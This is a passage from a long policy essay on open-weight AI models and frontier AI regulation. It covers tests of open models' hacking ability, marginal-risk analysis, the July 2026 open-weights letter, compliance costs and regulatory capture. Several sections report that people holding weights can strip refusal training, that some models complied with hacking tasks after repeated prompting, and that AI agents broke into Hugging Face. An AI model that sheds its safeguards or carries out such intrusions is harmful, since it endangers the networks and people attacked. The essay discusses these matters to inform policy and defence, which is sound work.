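Most of the remedies discussed so far, such as repairing a filter or ordering a recall, depend on the developer still controlling its model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control for good, because other people can remove the safeguards, run the model in private and keep their copies.

An official who wrongly clears an open model therefore can't correct the mistake later, as they could with a closed one. That is a reason to check open models at least as carefully. But wrongly blocking an open model also does harm, because people use these models for things that closed ones do badly or not at all. In addition, the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which don't need a Western government's permission to publish them.

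An open model and a closed model with identical abilities could get opposite results from the same test. The closed model's developer can base its safety case on safeguards and monitoring. The open model's developer can't rely on either, and has to show that the model couldn't do serious harm even with its safeguards removed, or that it adds little to what attackers already have. Most of the argument about open models is about whether this difference would be fair.

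### Can safeguards be made to last?

The most common safeguard that stays with a published model is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. The institute's testers rarely needed to do so; DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* relays a similar finding by the non-profit SaferAI that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given.

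These developers may have put little effort into refusals, so the results are weak evidence about what a determined developer could achieve. Attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model provide better evidence. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data before training models on the rest. This did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection.

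That is encouraging, but the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of the size of the largest open models today. The method suits dangers that depend on specialised facts, but hacking depends largely on programming skill, which is what most customers are paying for, so there is no obvious text to leave out of the training data.

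Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the best open model of autumn 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. The reduction doesn't seem to have been enough. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the published model matched Anthropic's restricted model on simulated networks and refused none of the hacking tasks. It might have done even better without the reduction, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on this kind of precaution yet. For now, officials should assume that anyone who wants an open model without safeguards can have one.

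### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Reports soon followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts and helped to organise. The letter urges the US government not to restrict open models.

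Much of the press coverage was about who had signed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that they had the most to gain from a crackdown. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models.

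OpenAI changed sides quickly. It was already among the 32 launch-day signatories counted in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google had signed by 27 July, and Amazon and SpaceX also joined. By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 companies and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

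The number of signatories isn't very good evidence that the letter is right. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent out the machines, and start-ups save money when they don't have to pay OpenAI. Anthropic makes its money from closed models. Since everyone involved has a commercial interest, the arguments matter more than who signed.

### What open models are good for

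The signatories' main economic argument is about competition. A start-up or university can build on an open model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for routine work. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a "duopoly" and open models as the only counterweight to it. It compares this with Linux, the free operating system that ended Microsoft's dominance of servers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also stresses competition. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), it joined a university-led group in asking for more American investment in open models, arguing that they bring local control and lower costs.

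Local control lets a company keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work and use it for as long as it likes. The case for local control became much stronger in June, when Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 overnight because of a government letter, which would not have affected a hospital running an open model. For this reason, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the signatories' worry about government restrictions was reasonable.

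Researchers outside the big companies also need weights for some of their work, and AISI uses them for some kinds of safety research. Lambert and Xu go further and apply a saying from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The comparison only partly works. When thousands of people read a program's source code, one of them may spot a mistake, and the maintainers can send everyone a corrected version. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, although outsiders can find bad behaviour by testing. More importantly, a later version can't take a dangerous ability away from the people who want it, because they will keep the old version.

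The signatories' best security argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Closed models often refuse to help with security work, and GPT-6 Astra usually refuses such requests from defenders without special access. An open model will help anyone. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into last summer, has used GLM-5.2 for defence.

They also argue that relying on a few closed providers is dangerous. If someone breaches one of these companies, or its model fails in a way that outsiders can't detect, thousands of customers would have the same problem at once. The intrusions of summer 2026 support this, since the models involved came from closed developers and outsiders learned about the incidents late. But the closed providers had records to search afterwards, while a criminal who runs an open model on their own computer may leave no record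 that anyone else sees.

These arguments are strong against a ban but much weaker against testing a model before its developer publishes the weights, because a model that passes would still give people all of the benefits. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible for products that a company can recall, but a developer cannot withdraw open weights once the harm has been demonstrated.

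### Anthropic's position and its critics

Dario Amodei replied to the letter within days in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

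Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable models from start-ups and universities exempt. The tests would look for hacking, biological and alignment risks. He also wants tighter controls on chips and on large-scale distillation, mostly because he fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than America's, a danger that exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

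Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including what it says about competition and customer control, but he disagrees about who gains most from open access. The signatories expect it to help defenders, while he thinks it at least as likely to help attackers. In his example from biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests to settle the question case by case.

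Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business. David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture in the scrutiny of open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) was more moderate. It found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. It wanted rules based on capability and risk rather than on openness alone.

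Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models the same on paper, but he doesn't say what result would count as a pass. If a model with dangerous abilities can pass as long as its developer monitors it, Anthropic's models can pass and an equally capable open model can't, because its developer can't monitor the copies people download. The rule would then in effect ban open models near the frontier. That might be the right outcome for a model that could help start a pandemic, but people who propose mandatory testing ought to admit that it could have this effect.

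The two camps probably agree more than the quarrel suggested. Microsoft, which helped organise the letter, now asks for mandatory government testing too, and Anthropic doesn't want a ban. Their main disagreement is about how much extra danger would justify keeping a model's weights private.

### How much does one more open model add?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to answer this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that people often showed that an open model could help with something harmful and stopped there, without asking whether a search engine would have helped just as much. Their test has six steps. Here they are with hacking as the example:

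1. Identify the threat. "Cyberattacks" is too vague. Suppose that a criminal gang of moderate skill uses an open model to break into a mid-sized company's network.
2. Work out the existing risk. Without the new model, the gang could buy stolen passwords, rent ransomware, or use an older open model or illegally resold access to a closed one.
3. Work out the existing defences. The company may have security updates, intrusion alarms and backups, and good practice would stop most attacks.
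4. Find evidence of the release's marginal risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, for instance by patching software faster.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that someone who disagrees can see exactly where.

In 2024 Kapoor and his co-authors judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but the marginal risk is no longer low.

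Kimi K3 is a fairly reassuring case, because criminals with access to a good closed model would have gained little by switching to it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes tested the model's hacking ability in July, before Moonshot published the weights. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2%.

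The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months later, are less reassuring. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports AISI's December tests. On a small simulated corporate network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better, but the results suggest that the two models are about equally good at hacking. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Anyone in the world could download Kimi less than five months after the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5.

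Price is also part of the marginal risk. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI estimated in July that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The lower price is the benefit to start-ups that Lambert and Xu describe, but it also lets a gang attack about 45 times as many targets for the same money.

The tests still don't measure how much damage would result. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and a gang also has to choose its targets, avoid arrest and collect the money. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had reasoned similarly in early October, when he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had released an open model as good as Claude Mythos Preview in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, its weights had been public for more than a month,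 and little had changed.

A run of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published at the end of that month, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He still expects a costly period of repairs, not a collapse of public infrastructure. His prediction is useful because it could be proved wrong, and both sides of this debate usually avoid making such predictions. But a month was too short to test it, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool. The NCSC announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks only in late November.

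The marginal-risk test also has a weakness that matters more as open models improve. Each new model looks harmless next to the one before it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each release increases the yearly damage from hacking by 5% over what existing tools cause. Regulators might wave through every one of them. After twelve releases the damage would have grown by about 80%:

$$1.05^{12} \approx 1.80$$

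Officials could reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the start of the year. But they would then count dangers against a new American model even when a Chinese model has already made those dangers available to everyone. Both comparisons are useful, because the fixed one measures how quickly society needs to improve its defences and the moving one measures whether stopping a particular release would achieve anything.

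As I read the test, the marginal risk from hacking is greatest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, and close to zero for a second model that only equals it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach its level, and it came from a company that no Western regulator could have stopped.

### How far behind are open models?

If open models trail closed ones by a predictable amount, tests of closed models give everyone else advance warning of what open models will be able to do. Several groups have measured the lag. Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Epoch AI used its own general index to calculate the average lag of the leading open models over the first months of 2026.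 For hacking, Barry used a separate Epoch AI index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI ran its own tests.

| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
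| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from people measuring the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

The measured lag of open models also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka leaves out models the public couldn't use, and he notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's hacking index includes Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, two months before the public could use a model of that class. Counting from April would add two months to the lag of any open model that reached this level.

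Hacking is also a different skill from general ability, and closed models made some of their largest gains in it during 2026. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but it scored less than half as much as the best American models in the two institutes' hacking test.

AISI's range of four to seven months mainly reflects different results on two kinds of test. On short tasks that test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On long attacks through a simulated network, it got only as far as a model released seven months before it. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated how far behind they were.

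Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

AISI measured open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025, and found that it had shrunk by July 2026. In December, the institute found that the lag had broadly held since July. The danger can still grow while the lag holds steady, because open models are following the same path as closed ones a few months later. When closed models make a large jump, open models are likely to make one too.

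### What defenders can do in the meantime

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, could get through Zero Energy, the hardest British test network, which had defeated both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model of similar ability to GPT-6 Astra will appear between January and April 2027. This agrees with the NCSC's assessment, which Martin quotes, that open models are likely to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

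AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. They can use those systems to search their own software for flaws, fix the worst ones and replace equipment that can't be fixed. Organisations without such access can still take ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and keeping backups offline. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged everyone to prepare. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies thought nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users any longer.

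Repairing a software flaw can reveal it to attackers. Firefox is open source, so its programmers publish a repair in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Anyone who reads the repair can work out what was wrong. Skilled attackers have always done this, but it took time. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

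Lambert points out that the attack in this experiment still requires getting people to visit a harmful website. But the experiment does mean that defenders can't always count on having several months. They have months before open models match the abilities of the best closed ones, but perhaps only days between the publication of a fix and an attack that uses it. Software makers could respond without any regulation of AI, by sending out security updates more often or by holding back a fix's source code until most users have installed it.

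### Five policies for open weights

Governments have roughly five options and could combine several. The last column matters a lot now because the best open models are Chinese.

| Policy | What the developer has to do | Effect on models published in China |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Little or nothing | None |
| Testing before publication | Let outsiders test the model before its weights come out | Foreign testers can give a warning if the developer offers early access, but can't require it |
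| Staged release | Offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later | None unless the developer agrees, although Moonshot already does this |
| Legal safe harbour | Meet agreed conditions in exchange for legal protection | Indirect, by giving users an American alternative |
| Limits above a capability threshold | Keep the weights private if the model is too dangerous | A government can restrict lawful use at home, but can't stop foreign publication or criminal use |

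The EU partly exempts open models from its rules. Developers who publish a model under a genuinely open licence don't have to prepare some of the AI Act's technical documents, though they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of open frontier models have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones. This is a sensible line, since thousands of small open models pose no serious danger and their developers can't afford lawyers. The American testing framework reportedly leaves out all open models, even though mistakes with these models are the hardest to correct.

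Testing before publication is most useful if testers also try to train the model to be more dangerous, as an attacker could. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3. They concluded that publishing it would add only slightly to the biological abilities already available from open models. This is an example of the marginal-risk test, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

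The two institutes' work on Kimi K3 shows that governments can also test a Chinese model before its weights come out, if the developer offers it as a service first. Moonshot AI released the next version the same way. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in late October that people could use the model immediately and that the weights would follow by 4 November, which gave outsiders less than two weeks to test it first. AISI published its results on 8 December, more than a month after the weights came out. A staged release would be much more useful if it lasted long enough for testers to finish and for defenders to act on what they found. A government could require this of American developers, but it would have to ask Chinese ones or reach an agreement with Beijing.

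In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a safe harbour, which would reward American AI companies instead of ordering them to act. These companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. They would get it if they committed to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that many developers choose Chinese models because American companies publish theirs irregularly.

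This is a clever idea because it gives companies a reason to accept testing and gives users more open models. But it would not stop a criminal from downloading Kimi. A company that had promised regular releases would also have an incentive to find a lenient evaluator, so the government would need to choose or at least supervise the evaluators.

Of the five policies, only limits on releasing models above a capability threshold would keep a dangerous model's weights private. These limits make the most sense for biology, where defence is slow and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. For hacking, a fixed limit would soon stop American developers from publishing capabilities that Chinese developers had already made available. In early December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in general ability and well behind China's Kimi K3.1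 Pro. If Ergo is similarly behind in hacking, blocking its release would not have protected anyone.

A limit could instead apply only to models that are clearly more dangerous than anything already open. Ergo would probably pass, while an open copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would not until someone else published an equivalent. But the least careful developer in the world would then determine what everyone else may publish. That may be tolerable for hacking, since withholding a second model with the same ability does little good. The rule is much worse for biological weapons, because every additional model without safeguards could reach someone who would not have found or managed to run the first.

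## Would oversight slow innovation and protect the largest companies?

Critics of oversight often combine two objections. The first is that review takes time and money and keeps useful products from people who want them. The second is that the largest developers can easily afford review and may shape it to keep out rivals. These objections need separate evidence, because a cheap rule could still favour the largest companies by giving their models an official seal, while an expensive rule that applied only to them would help their smaller competitors.

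### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of the burden on companies are about paperwork. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports on frontier models would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to report, which comes to about 333 hours each if all 15 did. The US Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected that the real burden would be much heavier.

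In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. For the Commerce rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. In a later article for AEI, he used a similar method on New York's RAISE Act, before legislators reduced its requirements, and got between 1,070 and 2,810 hours. The table converts these hours into money at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian estimate that Rinehart cites, and compares the result with $500 million, the revenue above which the heavier state duties apply.

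| Rule and estimate | Hours in the first year | Cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports, official | 333 | $33,500 | 0.007% |
| Commerce reports, highest chatbot estimate | 1,140 | $114,700 | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act, lowest chatbot estimate | 1,070 | $107,700 | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act, highest chatbot estimate | 2,810 | $282,700 | 0.06% |

A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and Rinehart himself calls all of these estimates "heroic". But the true figures would have to be many times higher to matter to the companies concerned. If outside lawyers did all 2,810 hours of work at $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $2.8 million, which is about 0.6% of $500 million and about 0.02% of the roughly $13 billion OpenAI took in during 2025.

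These figures exclude the testing itself, which costs more. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time attacking GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, which would cost about $2 million at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding staff. But no law required this, and a law adds only the cost of work a company would otherwise have skipped. Continuous outside assessment, which the FRONTIER Act would require of the very largest developers, would probably cost much more.

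Some estimates for the EU are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before European legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so it is very weak evidence of what overseeing a frontier model would cost.

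The total cost of a rule depends heavily on how many companies it covers. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours, about a third of the official figure for the Commerce reports. But the requirement could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, so the estimated first-year total was up to $354 million. Rules for a handful of frontier developers can require far more work from each company and still cost the economy much less.

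### What delay costs

Delay can be much more expensive than paperwork. Suppose a company with $13 billion in annual revenue has a new model that would raise its sales by 10% (an invented figure). Holding the model back for 30 days would cost the company about $107 million, nearly 400 times the highest paperwork cost in the table. Customers would also wait a month longer for the model's improvements.

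Delays in 2026 ranged from about two weeks for GPT-5.6 to 18 days for Claude Fable 5, and the federal review can take up to 30 days. Testing models that are nearly ready for launch makes the results more accurate, but it also means the review comes when a delay hurts developers most.

A delay before release doesn't necessarily slow innovation. If every model comes out 30 days late, the public stays a month behind. The gap grows if the developer's own staff must also wait, because companies now use each model to help build the next one. A developer that builds four models a year in sequence, and can't use any of them during a 30-day review, could lose up to 120 days of that help every year. The break-ins of summer 2026 are a strong reason for checks before internal use, but those checks are also the most likely to slow research.

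### What opponents of SB 1047 predicted

The best-known predictions of damage were about SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, partly because it required developers to be able to shut a model down. By then, legislators had limited that requirement to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it.

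Nobody can check these predictions directly, because the bill never became law. Its lighter successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and Californian companies have kept releasing many of the world's strongest models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. Having to publish a safety framework and report incidents therefore doesn't seem to have slowed frontier development much.

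That is weak evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's outside audits, shutdown requirement and exposure to lawsuits over unreasonable precautions. Progress might also have been faster without SB 53, and the statistics don't count start-ups that were never founded because of a law. But the boom doesn't show that the veto saved the industry either. Illinois will provide the first real evidence on one of the disputed duties when its annual audits begin in 2028.

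Opponents have also had some success in making later laws less strict. The 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, so that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### How rules could come to serve the largest developers

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, thought that capture was the normal result and that "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI.

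The simplest way a rule can favour large companies is by imposing fixed costs. The highest cost estimate for the RAISE Act, $282,700, is trivial to OpenAI but would be 14% of the revenue of a start-up that sells $2 million of software a year. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small firms, but somebody has to set the threshold and can later change it. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that California's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the state's definitions need updating. Annual reviews are sensible because the technology changes quickly, but they also give lobbyists a regular chance to press for changes.

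Smaller developers' complaints in August 2026 were more about recognition and access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies attended when officials went through the federal testing framework. Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Leaving open models out of the framework means their developers avoid the review but may also be unable to get the approval. Some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model.

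It is reasonable to fear that customers will treat a government review as an endorsement. A bank's purchasing department has little ability to judge whether a model is safe, and would probably welcome an official list of reviewed models. Being on that list could help the largest companies even if the review cost nothing and officials never rejected anyone. This is still a prediction about what customers will do. The government could reduce the problem by letting any developer volunteer for testing and by stating publicly that a completed review is not an endorsement.

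Research on other industries partly supports the worry about access. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American regulations and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from other groups did not. Officials wrote those rules in public, so business influence may be even harder to resist when they discuss an unpublished framework with a few invited companies.

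However, the experts who study capture in AI policy mostly worry that it will produce too little regulation. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts' main concerns were an absence of rules, weak rules, and rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said that companies gain influence through agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly compares some calls for more evidence before regulating with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to watch how officials write the rules, but not a general reason to have none.

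### A start-up that adapts an open model

Supporters of the current laws reply that small firms are exempt. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This reply is harder to apply to a start-up that further trains a very large open model, because the model may exceed the compute threshold even though the start-up is tiny.

Suppose the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about as many as the largest open models today, and the start-up trains it on another 10 billion tokens. The usual formula gives:

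$$6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{12}) \times 10^{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}$$

This is about a six-hundredth of California's threshold of $10^{26}$. The estimate is probably too high, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

California's total includes later training as well as the original run, but the statute appears to count only the computing power that a company itself has used when defining a frontier developer. A start-up that fine-tunes another developer's model therefore probably does not have to include the original training, which could put it over the threshold immediately. However, JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute, so the start-up may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt.

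In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear whether this also covers companies that change a model's weights, but the start-up is far below the compute threshold anyway. The EU treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model in the systemic-risk class, that third is at least $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly 20 times what the start-up used.

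The exemption therefore works under all three laws. A company would need around 56 million chip-hours to cross California's threshold by itself. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $170 million, more than a small business is likely to spend.

Proposals that aren't yet law are more likely to affect the start-up. Brundage and colleagues would count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extended a model's abilities, whether by further training or by adding tools. That makes sense for safety reasons, since a small company could make a general model excellent at hacking. But many start-ups exist to extend what a model can do. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, the trade group Chamber of Progress has warned that thresholds based on the cost of computation could catch harmless systems and miss smaller models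 that pose real risks. Any exemption for small firms would also miss some risky models.

Oversight can also hurt exempt start-ups indirectly. If a rule discouraged American developers from publishing their models, a start-up that builds on published models would be left with Chinese ones or none. Its customers might also ask why its product lacks the government's approval. These effects are harder to measure than hours spent on compliance, but they probably matter more to most small companies.

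### Microsoft and Anthropic ask for rules

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the law would let the government halt the release of models it considered too dangerous. Smith also wants to ban private companies from building AI to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) quotes him explaining that the industry has built a system that nobody in it "controls or feels fully accountable to address".

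In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, the accompanying policy paper, Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. Companies and independent experts would also run their own tests. Governments could respond to worrying results in steps, from demanding more information or safeguards to restricting access to computing power. Cloud companies would have to check who was obtaining frontier-scale computing.

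Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and of trying to keep smaller rivals from catching up. The second charge doesn't fit the testing proposal well, because the tests would cover only the most advanced models, and Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. Microsoft also asked for licences for advanced models in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023), so its position isn't a sudden response to this year's competition.

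Microsoft's interests are easier to see in the details. It rents out the computers on which people run open models, and The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* attributes the company's support for these models to that business. An exemption for open weights protects it. Checking the identity of cloud customers would burden Microsoft too, but a small cloud company would find it harder. Microsoft also wants governments to build on existing industry practices and involve industry experts "from the start", while keeping the final decisions themselves. Officials need that expertise, but involving industry this closely is also how regulatory capture would begin.

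Amodei's September essay goes further than testing. He wants companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and gives two reasons: AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
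2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including required risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission.

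Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of development would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that evaluators invited in by Anthropic lack.

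Slowing down could also be expensive for Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the company made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs its sales to grow quickly. Anthropic would benefit from a limit on its rivals, but much less from one that also held back its own products.

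Other companies and investors want much less regulation. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules over state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also backed it early, even though OpenAI says it would welcome federal safety requirements. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026.

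The critics also disagree about what strict rules would do. Bolt (2026) argues in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* that the large companies want federal rules in order to limit open-source competitors. President Trump has asked why they would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule could hardly both protect the large companies from competition and bankrupt them. The effect depends on which companies a rule covers and how strict it is, so it makes little sense to say that AI regulation in general favors the largest developers.

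### When rivals agree to slow down

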